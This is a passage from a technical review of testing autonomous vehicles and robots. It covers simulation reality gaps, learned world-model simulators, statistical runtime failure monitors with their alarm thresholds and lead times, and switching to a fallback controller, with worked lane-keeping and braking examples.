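| State estimator runs on a sleep timer instead of a sensor signal | Yes | No | No |
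| Camera motion timed with a different clock | Yes | No | No |
| System clock runs at 800 Hz instead of 1,000 Hz | No | No | Yes |
| Calculation overwrites values that it still needs | No | No | No |

Eight faults appeared in the emulator, six in the real flight and only four in the test on the drone's own computer. That test missed the two sensor faults because it wrote sensor readings directly into memory, bypassing the faulty code. Special electronics connected to the input pins would probably have revealed both.

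Real flights did not confirm the two timing faults that appeared on the emulator. The emulator distorted time, and Mandrioli notes that using a different clock is not strictly a fault as long as the clocks agree. The mismatched units had no effect in flight because the real drone does not use the faulty number. The simulated set-ups used it because they had no motors to measure.

Both simulated set-ups missed the slow clock because their physics advanced with that same clock. A slow clock can make the lane-keeping car with two steps of delay unstable. If its computer's clock runs at 800 Hz instead of 1,000, each control step lasts 25% longer and each command moves the car 25% further. This raises bK from 0.5 to 0.625, past the limit of 0.618, and the real car swings wider and wider. A simulator that moves the car one step each time the software completes a step would still show a stable car.

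The last fault did not disturb any flights because feedback compensated for it, just as feedback compensated for the car's worn steering. But the code no longer implements the designer's equations, so the drone may still fail, for example in wind.

The study tested one drone on one flight path, and several results depend on how the team built its set-ups. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that a more realistic set-up does not always reveal more. Mandrioli recommends choosing set-ups that leave out different things, instead of making each as realistic as possible. The differences help to locate faults. For example, a fault that appears in the emulator and in real flight, but not in the hardware test on the drone's computer, is probably in the code that the hardware test skips. The slow clock shows a limit of this approach, because both simulated set-ups had the same omission and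 only a real flight could reveal it.

Of 30 real flights with the correct software, four crashed immediately for no apparent reason. The team also had only the drone's own estimate of its position, whereas a simulator provides the true position.

### False confidence and false alarms

In their mapping, Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of wrong simulator result. A simulator creates false confidence when it misses a failure that happens in reality, and a false alarm when it shows a failure that doesn't. Suppose the lane-keeping car has K = 0.5. If the real delay is three steps but the simulated delay is one, the simulated car returns to the centre while the real car swings out of its lane. If the real delay is two steps but the simulated delay is three, only the simulated car leaves its lane.

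False alarms cost working time, because engineers look for a defect that the car does not have. They may even make the real car worse by lowering its gain to satisfy the simulator. False confidence can cost lives and is harder to discover. Suppose a car would fail in 20 of 1,000 situations, and the simulator gives these verdicts:

| | Real car passes | Real car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car passes | 931 | 5 |
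| Simulated car fails | 49 | 15 |

Engineers could test all 64 simulated failures on a track and would find that 23% are real. To find the five real failures that the simulator missed, they would have to search through 936 simulated passes.

The simulated and real verdicts agree in 94.6% of situations. A simulator that passed the car every time would agree in 98% and be useless, because it would never predict a failure. A validation report should therefore state separately how many simulated passes and how many simulated failures were confirmed in real tests.

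### A small car in four set-ups

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests with real driving. The study used a Donkey Car, a small model vehicle, on indoor tracks a few metres across. Cameras around the track measured the car's position, and a simulator contained a copy of the car and the track.

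The team tested two driving systems. One was a network that had learned from 50 real laps to turn camera images into driving commands. The other had no learned components and used LiDAR to detect obstacles and plan a path around them. Both passed every run on an easy course. The table gives the number of failed runs on a harder course, with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and in an unfamiliar room.

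| System and course | Real driving | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| LiDAR system, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| LiDAR system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

The pure simulation gave false alarms for the camera network on the harder course and false confidence in the unfamiliar room. No general correction, such as assuming the simulator is too strict, would fix both errors.

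To find the causes, the team measured three kinds of gap. For the actuation gap, they sent the same commands to the real and the simulated car. On left turns, the real car's turning radius was 1.79 metres, and the simulated car's was 0.81 metres smaller. On right turns the radii differed by only 0.16 metres, so somebody may have tuned the simulator on those. In the throttle test, the simulated car reportedly travelled 30% further than the real one at a 70% lower average speed. These figures are hard to reconcile, since each run lasted three seconds.

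Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed nearly all of the steering error, as expected when the real car carries out the commands. In braking, it matched the real speed and deceleration more closely than pure simulation did, but the braking distance was about 5 centimetres too long, compared with an error of 2 centimetres in simulation. The stated conclusion that it also improved braking is therefore only partly right.

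To measure the perception gap, the team compared simulated and mixed-reality images of obstacles with real ones. On a scale where 1 means identical pictures, the simulated images had a structural similarity of 0.21 to the real ones, and the mixed-reality images had 0.93. A high value is expected for mixed reality, because most of the image is the real camera picture. The virtual objects did not always appear in the right place. With two obstacles at 160 centimetres, the outlines of the virtual and real objects overlapped by only 29%.

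The behaviour gap is the difference between how the car drives in a test setup and how it drives in reality. The team measured it with the Fréchet distance, which is how far apart two paths get when both are followed from start to finish. For the camera network on the harder course, the distance from the real path was 3.25 metres in pure simulation, 3.55 metres with the real vehicle and simulated images, and 0.30 metres in mixed reality. Using the real vehicle did not reduce the gap for this network when the images were still simulated.

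An extra experiment traced the LiDAR system's real failures to perception. When the team gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. The distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The simulator had missed the failures because its LiDAR data were too clean.

The number of runs is small. If the LiDAR system were equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, there would be about a 1 in 26 chance that all four failures occurred in the real runs. The two vehicle-in-the-loop failures are too few to show whether the failure rate in that set-up differs from the rate in either of the others. They also included a collision with a different obstacle, so even a matching failure count would not show that the test reproduced the real failures.

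A small indoor car also leaves out much of what matters on a road. It has no realistic suspension or weight distribution, moves at well under 1 metre per second, and is not exposed to rain, low sun or traffic. Both driving systems ran on a workstation in every set-up, so the tests could not reveal faults in an on-board computer. The simulator's graphics were not photorealistic, which may have enlarged the perception gap. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators, but the size of the gap could be quite different.

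### What researchers and companies check

The mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies of the reality gap in driving tests. In 76% of them, researchers try to reduce the gap, mostly by making scenarios, road users or sensor data more realistic. Some validation or measurement is reported in 94%, but only 26% use more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

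The 26% shows that most studies cannot link one kind of difference to another. A study that measures only image quality, for example, cannot show whether better images make the simulated car fail where the real one does. Even a study with several kinds of measurement may not establish which difference changed the verdict. The 26% is not the share of studies that compare simulated and real verdicts, and the mapping's main figures do not include that share.

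*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine testing experts at nine companies in six countries. Eight of them described testing with several of the set-ups in the table. The companies do not always follow a fixed order, and engineers return to earlier set-ups when the software or the scenarios change. The experts judge a simulator by its purpose. One that is good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing.

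One expert said that a network can behave differently after engineers convert it from its training software and shrink it to fit the vehicle's small computer. To shrink it, they may store its weights with fewer digits (quantisation), remove some of its connections (pruning), or train a smaller network to imitate it (distillation). The experts said they rerun the simulation tests after such changes.

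The repeated tests also need to use the new timing. Suppose compression raises the lane-keeping car's gain from 0.5 to 0.65 but makes the network fast enough to cut the delay from two steps to one. The stability limit rises from 0.618 to 1, so the car is stable. Testing the compressed network with the old two-step delay would wrongly show the car to be unstable. If the network turns out no faster on the real computer, a test that assumes a one-step delay would miss a real instability.

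Some critical failures occurred only occasionally, and testers could not reproduce them. None of the experts knew a reliable way to decide when the scenarios were realistic and complete enough. The study relies on what people said about their own companies, and the researchers found seven of the nine through existing contacts, so other companies may work differently.

Agrawal, Zech and Vierhauser (2024) report in *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* that drone developers have fewer established procedures. Two popular simulators, Gazebo and AirSim, offer steady or random wind but don't calculate how buildings redirect it, so a drone that passes in simulated wind may still fail near buildings. Agrawal and colleagues propose assigning each test one of four levels of fidelity, from component tests to field flights. They always run the lower levels first because a failure there is less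 dangerous. This order makes sense, but Mandrioli's results show that passing a higher level does not make the lower ones unnecessary.

### Simulators that learned from data

A conventional simulator calculates motion from equations, and somebody has to build each scene. A world model can instead learn from recordings to generate the camera image that follows each action. The robot policy chooses its next action from that image, which closes the loop, but the simulator is now a learned component with its own errors.

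Developers usually validate such a simulator by checking whether policies that succeed more often in reality also succeed more often in the generated videos. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested whether the policies also fail in the same way. They compared three things:

- the reason for the failure, such as reaching for the wrong object or dropping the right one;
- the stage of the task at which the failure happens;
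- the conditions under which a policy changes from success to failure, such as a small shift of an object.

The benchmark includes a real humanoid robot, but its main results come from RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots. The team ran five policies on 20 tasks in RoboTwin, 50 times each, and repeated the runs in seven world models from the same starting scenes. They also ran RoboTwin a second time to see how much the results vary by chance.

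| Comparison with the first RoboTwin runs | RoboTwin again | Best world model | Worst world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates across policies | 0.94 | 0.60 | −0.31 |
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 6 points | 16 points | 34 points |
| Correlation of failure stages across policies | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.12 |

The world model with the correlation of 0.60 for success rates reached only 0.05 for failure stages. A developer could use it to choose between policies, though not very reliably, and would learn almost nothing about where each policy fails. In one task, a robot had to arrange blocks by size. In RoboTwin, 66% of one policy's runs failed while it was grasping the small block and 16% while it was placing it. In a world model called DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. A developer who relied on those videos would try to improve the placing,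 even though most runs in RoboTwin failed during grasping.

To test the third point, Zhang and colleagues chose 60 pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate in RoboTwin differed by at least 30 percentage points between the two scenes. They then remeasured the success rates with new random numbers, so that lucky runs would not exaggerate the differences. The world models understated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%, but four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

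This gives false confidence where it matters most, because testers use small changes in a scene to find out how much a policy can tolerate. The correlations are uncertain, since each compares only five policies within a task and three of those are versions of the same model. The RoboTwin results also use a simulator as the reference, so they measure how well one simulator imitates another and don't include the additional gap between RoboTwin and a physical robot.

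### Validating a simulator for one claim

No simulator is valid for everything, so engineers need to validate it for a particular statement about the plant. Suppose the claim is that the lane-keeping car, with K = 0.5 and two steps of delay, stays within 1 metre of the centre when the wind pushes it by at most 0.07 metres per step. One possible procedure combines the lessons of these studies:

1. **Write down the claim and the permitted error.** Include the road, the weather, the version of the network and the computer. The earlier calculation gave a largest possible offset of 0.91 metres. The claim therefore holds if the real path always stays within 9 centimetres of the simulated one, but a larger gap could make it false.
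2. **List the effects on which the claim depends, and say which are real in each set-up.** Here they include steering strength, delay, wind and camera errors. At least one set-up has to include each effect, and no simulated clock should depend on the clock under test.
3. **Adjust the simulator using some of the physical runs and keep the others for checking.** Otherwise the comparison shows only that somebody could fit the simulator to those runs.
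4. **Repeat identical runs, both real and simulated.** If two real runs already differ by 10 centimetres, a difference of 10 centimetres from the simulator does not prove that the simulator is wrong, but it is too large for this claim.
5. **Choose the test cases and record the simulated verdicts before driving.** Some cases should be a random sample of the claimed conditions. Others should be simulated failures and near misses, which the team can try at low speed, with soft obstacles or with a safety driver.
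6. **Count simulated passes and simulated failures separately.** If 30 randomly chosen simulated passes all hold in reality, up to about 10% of such passes could still be false, by the rule of three. A claim about rarer failures needs more physical runs or a wider margin.
7. **Compare the whole course of each run as well as the verdict.** Suppose the simulator makes both the steering and the slope of the road a fifth too weak (b = 0.8 and w = 0.08 instead of 1 and 0.1). The simulated car then settles 0.2 metres off centre with a command of −0.1, exactly like the real one. But if tyres with more grip raise b by 30%, the simulated car stays stable and the real one doesn't. A run that starts 1 metre off centre exposes the error, because the simulated car returns more slowly.
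8. **When verdicts differ, replace one part at a time.** Giving the planner the true obstacle positions showed that perception caused the small car's failures. Real steering with simulated images would have left the cause hidden.
9. **State where the agreement ends.** If the team compared only dry roads and winds up to 0.07 metres per step, a simulated pass in the rain is a prediction that nobody has checked.

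## Monitors that watch the system while it runs

A car or robot in use may encounter conditions that engineers didn't test, or fail in conditions they did test. To detect this, a runtime monitor computes a score from the machine's data at each step and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

### What a monitor can read

The table sorts monitors by the data they use, with examples from the lane-keeping car.

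| Data | Score | A failure it catches | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Distance from the current picture to the most similar training pictures | Snow covers the lane markings | New tyres make the steering too strong |
| Policy's output | Disagreement between successive plans | The network wavers between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right | The network steadily plans to go straight on while the road slopes |
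| Plant | Difference between the measured movement and the movement a model predicts | New tyres make the steering too strong | The car correctly carries out a bad command |
| Requirement | 1 metre minus the measured distance from the centre | The car drifts towards the edge, for whatever reason | The network reports 0 while the car drifts |

None of the four would detect a camera that was misaligned from the start of the drive, because the loop hides the offset, as described earlier.

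**Input monitors.** *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) tested input monitors on a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. One monitor compared the policy's embedding of the scene (a list of numbers that a network computes from its input) with embeddings from successful runs. In familiar conditions, the policy failed in 9% of runs, and the monitor caught only a quarter of those failures. When the box had an unfamiliar size, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but the monitor raised an alarm in every successful run. A policy can therefore succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. The same kind of monitor did well in another task, where a robot pushes an object across a table, because unfamiliar states happened to coincide with failure.

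Agia's monitor, STAC, checks the policy's output by testing whether successive plans agree. The policy predicts a chunk of actions, executes the first few and predicts again, so consecutive chunks overlap in time. At each step, STAC draws many plans and measures the statistical distance between them and the plans drawn at the previous step, using only the actions that overlap. It compares sets of plans because two single plans can differ without anything being wrong. For example, if passing a post on the left is as good as passing it on the right, the policy may choose left once and right the next time. STAC adds up the distances over the run.

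In the box task, STAC caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. But it caught only 44% of failures in tests where the policies' plans mostly stayed consistent even when they failed, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. Agia therefore added a vision-language model, which receives the video so far, the time limit and a description of the task, and judges whether the robot is making progress. Together the two monitors caught 93% of these failures, with a 7% increase in the false-alarm rate.

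For VLAs, the network's internal numbers may be more informative than its plans. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to turn the VLA's action embeddings into a failure score. They labelled each training run only as a success or a failure, since marking the exact moment of every mistake takes a lot of work. Because most of a failed run looks normal, training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one, rather than treating every step of the failed run as a failure. It also raises the average score after a failed run's sharpest jump in score above the average before it.

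The table compares this monitor, Hide-and-Seek, with two others on simulated manipulation tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that trigger no alarm, so random guessing gives about 50%.

| Monitor | OpenVLA, known tasks | OpenVLA, new tasks | π0, known tasks | π0, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the embedding (Mahalanobis distance) | 67.0% | 51.3% | 78.8% | 63.4% |
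| Plan consistency (STAC) | 66.5% | 62.4% | 61.9% | 49.0% |
| Hide-and-Seek | 85.2% | 83.4% | 88.5% | 89.2% |

STAC did far worse here than in Agia's box task, perhaps partly because Park and colleagues drew only ten plans per step and had to modify STAC for OpenVLA, which predicts single actions instead of chunks. Hide-and-Seek also had an advantage because it learned from failed runs, whereas STAC needs only successful ones. On a real robot arm with π0.5, Hide-and-Seek reached a balanced accuracy of 91 to 97%.

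The plant monitor compares how far the lane-keeping car moves with how far it should move. With no delay, a command of −0.5 should move the car half a metre. With the new tyres it moves 0.65 metres, so the monitor's score is the difference, 0.15 metres. As with learning in service, sensor error hides the difference when the car is nearly centred.

A monitor can also use a model of the plant to predict violations. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden Markov model, in which the system moves at random between states that the monitor can observe only indirectly. From the observations so far, the monitor estimates the probability of a violation within the next few steps. The learned transition probabilities are ranges, and the monitor uses the values that give the highest risk. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a car is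 near the edge of its lane, and from there a 10 to 20% chance that it leaves the lane within three steps. If there is no risk when the car is elsewhere in the lane, the overall risk is between 6 and 12%, and the monitor reports 12%. If the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges, the reported risk is never lower than the best possible estimate from the same observations, but wider ranges cause more false alarms.

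A monitor can check a requirement while the system runs by evaluating a temporal-logic formula, using the same robustness value as the search for failures. For requirements about something in a picture, *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) replaces the physical quantity with a distance between embeddings. In one example, a gripper should not be holding an object, and reference pictures show it not holding one. Over four steps, the distance to the nearest reference is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. With a threshold of 0.409, the margins are 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.019, so the monitor reports a violation at the fourth step, when the gripper has grasped the object. This works only if the encoder, the network that computes the embeddings, places the two situations far enough apart.

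### Where to set the threshold

A monitor raises constant false alarms if its threshold is too low and misses failures if it is too high. Conformal prediction can set the threshold the same way it bounds perception errors. For example, to keep false alarms to at most 5% of successful runs, engineers with 99 successful runs record the highest score from each and use the 95th smallest as the threshold.

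If a new successful run is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the last five places, which has a probability of 5%. Because this argument uses only ranks, it holds for any distribution of scores, even if the monitor is poor. In general, with N runs and a permitted error rate ε, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up.

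The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers could have collected. For any one set, the long-run false-alarm rate could easily be 3 or 7%. With fewer than 19 runs, k is larger than N, and no recorded score is high enough to guarantee 5%. In a test on a real robot that pushes a chair, Agia had only ten calibration runs. Even with the highest of the ten scores as the threshold, the guaranteed limit on the average false-alarm rate is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

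Park and colleagues let the threshold vary during the run because normal scores change as a task progresses. Their method still bounds the false-alarm rate over the whole run.

### When new runs no longer resemble the old ones

The rank argument assumes that the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Changes while the system is in service can easily break this assumption.

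- **A changed policy.** After retraining, a network may represent the same scene with quite different internal numbers, so the old threshold for those numbers means nothing. Even a small change can make successive plans agree less closely.
- **A new environment.** Suppose the highest scores follow a normal distribution, and a rougher road raises each of them by one standard deviation. The false-alarm rate then rises from 5 to 26%. A change that lowers the scores of failing runs is harder to notice because it only makes the monitor miss more of them.
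- **An intervention.** If a person corrects the robot halfway through, the rest of the run starts from a state that the policy might not have reached alone. Interventions also distort later calibration. Suppose every alarm stops the robot, and engineers recalibrate using only the runs that finished. The highest 5% of scores are missing from these runs, so the new threshold cuts off 5% of the remaining 95%. The monitor now raises alarms in almost 10% of successful runs, and each further round makes this worse.

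The box task shows how large the effect can be. Agia set all thresholds at the 95th percentile of 50 successful runs in familiar conditions. The embedding monitor then raised false alarms in 2% of new successful runs under the same conditions, but in 100% of successful runs when the size of the box changed. STAC's rate rose only from 6% to 7%. The guarantee covered neither monitor after the change, and STAC's rate probably stayed low because successful runs had consistent plans whatever the size of the box.

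### Bounding missed failures instead

Calibrating a monitor's alarm threshold on successful runs does not bound how many failures it misses. A monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy any bound on false alarms but miss every failure. To bound missed failures, engineers have to calibrate on failed runs.

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, do this for test pilots who fly aircraft whose dynamics are only partly known. In their simulated manoeuvre, the pilot commands the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. A flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor has to raise an alarm at least 0.25 seconds earlier. It works as follows:

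1. It takes the last three measurements, which are 0.05 seconds apart.
2. A linear model predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead.
3. The monitor compares this prediction with stored predictions from safe and unsafe flights. The score is the squared distance to the nearest unsafe one minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score means danger.
4. It converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, which the pilot can watch as a measure of risk. An alarm follows when this number reaches the permitted miss rate.

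The calibration used 50 unsafe flights with randomly chosen aircraft parameters. Feldman and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten such sets and tested each on 500 flights, and the share of missed failures stayed below the chosen bound. Their monitor raised fewer false alarms than every alternative except a simpler score that applied the 0.5 g limit directly to the predicted state. Their general method is therefore most useful when nobody can express the limit as a simple formula.

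The bound on misses does not limit false alarms, since a monitor that always raises an alarm would satisfy it. Guaranteeing a low miss rate also takes many failures. With 50 unsafe flights, the lowest possible bound is 1 in 51, or about 2%. A bound of 0.1% would take 999 unsafe flights, which is feasible only in simulation, and the guarantee then depends on the simulator.

Kapoor and colleagues measured the effect of such caution in a simulated navigation task, where the monitor had to detect when a robot reached its goal. They replaced the threshold that best balanced errors with a conformal one that limits missed detections. The share of true events detected rose from 83% to 93%, but the share of detections that were correct fell from 87% to 79%.

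### One step or the whole run

A guarantee for a single step is much weaker than one for a whole run. If the false-alarm probability is 5% at each step and the steps are independent, a successful run of 100 steps has a 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, scores at neighbouring steps are similar, so the chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%. Calibrating on the highest score from each run avoids this problem.

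The stronger guarantee, which covers all steps of a run together, can make a monitor much less useful. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a guarantee for one randomly chosen step, with a permitted error of 10% for both. The monitor estimates distances and speeds from small overhead pictures, subtracts a safety margin obtained by conformal prediction, and certifies a step as safe only if the requirement still holds. In one simulated case, a robot crossed a junction with pedestrians and kept enough distance in front of it at every step. The monitor certified 98.9% of steps as safe with the single-step guarantee, but only 54.2% with the guarantee for the whole run.

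The weaker guarantee has a serious flaw. When violations are rare, the monitor can get many of them wrong and still keep its average error below 10%. Hoxha and colleagues tested the monitor on recordings from Waymo cars, in which one requirement held at 96% of steps. The monitor certified 85% of all steps as safe, and 98.5% of these certificates were correct. But it also certified 31.9% of the steps at which the car violated the requirement. With the guarantee for whole runs, the monitor certified no unsafe step in any of the tests, but it certified only 52% of steps for this requirement.

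### Tests that stay valid at every step

Ordinary statistical tests assume a sample size fixed in advance and a single check of the result. A monitor checks after every step and stops at the first alarming result, so random fluctuations have many opportunities to cause a false alarm. Anytime-valid tests keep their bound on the probability of a false alarm however often the monitor checks.

One way to build such a test is to bet against the assumption that everything is in order. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and places a bet at every step. If the assumption is true, no bet is favourable, so the capital is not expected to grow. Ville's inequality then implies that a monitor that raises an alarm when its capital reaches 20 has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% over the whole run. The monitor needs no calibration runs.

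Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, apply this to a learned proof of safety. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is never negative and is at least 1 wherever the plant is unsafe. (It is small when the plant is safe, unlike the barrier function h in the section on perception errors.) If the expected value of B never rises from one step to the next, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most the starting value of B. But a certificate learned from data may be wrong, or stop being valid when the plant changes. At each step, the monitor multiplies its capital by

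1 + λ·(change in B),

where λ is the size of the bet, which it has to choose before it observes the change.

Suppose the lane-keeping car must stay within 1 metre of the centre, and B = x². With b = 1, K = 0.5 and no delay or disturbance, the offset halves at each step, so B falls to a quarter of its previous value and the certificate is valid. If the actuator strength rises to b = 5, each offset is 1.5 times as large as the last and B grows by a factor of 2.25. With λ = 1/B, the capital is the current B divided by the starting B.

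| Starting offset | Starting B | Car leaves its lane at step | Capital reaches 20 at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.01 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.2 m | 0.04 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 m | 0.25 | 2 | Not before the car leaves |

In the last row, the certificate allows a 25% chance that the car leaves the lane, so one run in which it does is only weak evidence against the certificate. The monitor tests whether the certificate is valid, not whether the car is about to leave its lane.

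Cao and colleagues also saw the opposite case. After they disturbed one simulated system, 47% of runs correctly raised an alarm that the certificate no longer held, although none became unsafe. They adapt the size of the bet, raising it when B has recently been increasing and betting nothing when B has been falling. With a valid certificate and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the highest false-alarm rate for any of 1,000 starting states was 0.9%, compared with 4.8% when λ was fixed at 1/B.

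They also tested the monitor on π0.5 in three manipulation tasks, where the robot's hand had to stay inside a box-shaped workspace. In 180 runs they introduced faults, such as rotating the motion commands or pushing the hand with a constant force. The robot stopped whenever the monitor raised an alarm.

| Alarm threshold | Faulty runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 46.1% |
| High at first, then falling | 36.1% |
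| Constant | 22.2% |
| Low at first, then rising | 10.6% |

The best result came with a weaker guarantee. The permitted false-alarm rate was 10%, but with a low threshold at the start, the formula given by Cao and colleagues guarantees only a rate of at most about 27%. In practice, the monitor raised no false alarms. Stopping the robot doesn't complete its task, and only 5.6% of faulty runs succeeded with the monitor, compared with 6.7% without it.

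The capital returns to 1 at the start of each run, so the bound applies to each run separately. With a bound of 5%, a fleet could average up to 50 false alarms per 1,000 good runs. To keep the probability of any false alarm in 1,000 good runs below 5%, the monitor would have to raise an alarm only when its capital reached 20,000, so it would detect real problems later.

### How many alarms are real

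The share of alarms that are real depends strongly on how often the system fails. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of good runs. If 1% of 10,000 runs fail, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 failures and raises false alarms in 495 of the 9,900 good runs. Only about 15% of the 585 alarms are real.

| Runs that fail | Real alarms per 10,000 runs | False alarms per 10,000 runs | Share of alarms that are real |
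|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

Researchers often test monitors on policies that fail a lot, because they need enough failures to measure how well the monitor detects them. In the chair task, Agia used ten successful and ten failed runs, and the policies in Park and colleagues' simulated tests failed 16% to 60% of the time. On a robot reliable enough to sell, a much larger share of the same monitor's alarms would be false. Park and colleagues also averaged their results over permitted false-alarm rates of 15, 20 and 25%. If a robot failed on 1% of runs, a monitor that caught 90% of failures and raised false alarms on 20% of successful runs would be right in only about 4% of its alarms.

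Combining monitors can increase false alarms. If two monitors each raise false alarms in 5% of good runs and either can stop the robot, up to 10% of good runs end early. Lowering the false-alarm rate increases the share of alarms that are real more than catching the last few failures does. In the 1% row, cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% of good runs raises that share from 15% to 48%, while catching every failure would raise it only to 17%.

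### Lead time

Lead time is the time between the alarm and the failure. It has to be long enough for a person or a fallback controller to take over and for the plant to then respond.

Suppose a crosswind pushes the lane-keeping car 0.1 metres towards the edge at every step, and a fallback controller needs three steps to take over and stop the drift. A monitor that raises an alarm when the car is 1 metre from the centre detects every such failure, but too late to prevent it. The alarm has to come at 0.7 metres or earlier. But this would cause a false alarm for the car in the section on searching for failures, which started 0.8 metres off centre and returned safely.

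Most accuracy figures don't reflect when the alarm came. Agia counts a failure as detected if the alarm comes at any point in the failed run, even after the robot has knocked something over, and describes the method as detecting failures while they happen, not predicting them. In the chair task, STAC caught 80% of failures after an average of 9.8 seconds, and the vision-language model caught 90% after 12.9 seconds. Together they caught all ten after an average of 9.6 seconds, but with only ten failures, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The times are measured from the start of the run, so they don't show how long before the failure the alarms came.

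Detection time is also misleading without accuracy. In the box task with unfamiliar sizes, the embedding monitor raised its alarms after 1.6 seconds on average and STAC after 14.7 seconds. The embedding monitor was so fast because it raised an alarm in every run.

Park and colleagues report time-weighted accuracy, a combined measure that gives less credit for late detections and can change which monitor scores higher. For π0 on known tasks, the Mahalanobis monitor had a lower balanced accuracy than Hide-and-Seek (78.8 against 88.5%) but a higher time-weighted accuracy (71.5 against 69.3%). On one set of known tasks with the real robot, an earlier monitor also had a higher balanced accuracy than Hide-and-Seek (99.2 against 96.6%). The paper's claim that Hide-and-Seek consistently beats every alternative is therefore too strong. Time-weighted accuracy does not measure whether anyone could still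 have prevented the failure after a detection.

Feldman and colleagues apply a stricter standard to the flight-test monitor, counting an alarm as missed if it comes less than 0.25 seconds before the aircraft becomes unsafe. That is still very little time for a pilot, who has to notice the alarm and move the controls before the aircraft can respond. Earlier alarms would require predicting further ahead, which is usually less accurate. Engineers should therefore measure the takeover time first, then report the share of failures with an alarm at least that far in advance, together with the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

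Stopping the robot at each alarm and counting the remaining failures directly tests whether the alarms come early enough. In one run by Cao and colleagues, the robot's hand left its workspace at step 206 when nothing stopped it. With the monitor, the alarm came at step 154 and the hand stayed inside. But under the strongest push and some of the rotated commands, the hand often left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated to trigger an alarm. To prevent such fast failures, the robot also needs protection that works without an alarm, such as a fixed speed limit.

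## Handing over to a fallback controller

An alarm prevents a failure only if something else can control the plant. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, a high-performance controller normally runs the plant, a simpler controller that engineers trust serves as a backup, and a switch selects one of them. According to Crenshaw (2008), the system has the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complex one. According to Zheng and colleagues, the learned controller is given authority only when the conditions for its safe use hold. Engineers therefore don't have to prove that the learned controller is safe.

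### When to switch

A car that is 10 metres from a wall at 15 metres per second has not hit anything yet, but ordinary brakes can no longer stop it in time. The switch therefore has to act while the plant is still in the recoverable set R, the states from which the fallback controller can keep it safe. The rule is

keep the learned controller if x′ is in R; otherwise use the fallback,

where x′ is the predicted state after the learned controller's next action and the time needed to switch.

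Engineers can calculate R in advance or test each state while the system runs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives an algorithm for the second option, which applies the proposed action to a model of the plant for one step, then simulates the fallback for a fixed number of further steps. The action passes if the plant stays within its limits throughout and ends in a region that it never leaves under the fallback. For a braking car, that region consists of states in which the car is stopped in front of the obstacle.

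Suppose a car drives at 15 metres per second and the fallback brakes at 6 m/s². Stopping takes 15²/(2 · 6) = 18.75 metres. Every 0.1 seconds spent raising the alarm and switching controllers adds 1.5 metres. The table shows what happens if an obstacle comes into view at 22 metres.

| Alarm and switching delay | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 18.75 m | Stops 3.25 m before the obstacle |
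| 0.1 s | 20.25 m | Stops 1.75 m before the obstacle |
| 0.2 s | 21.75 m | Stops 0.25 m before the obstacle |
| 0.3 s | 23.25 m | Hits the obstacle at 3.9 m/s |

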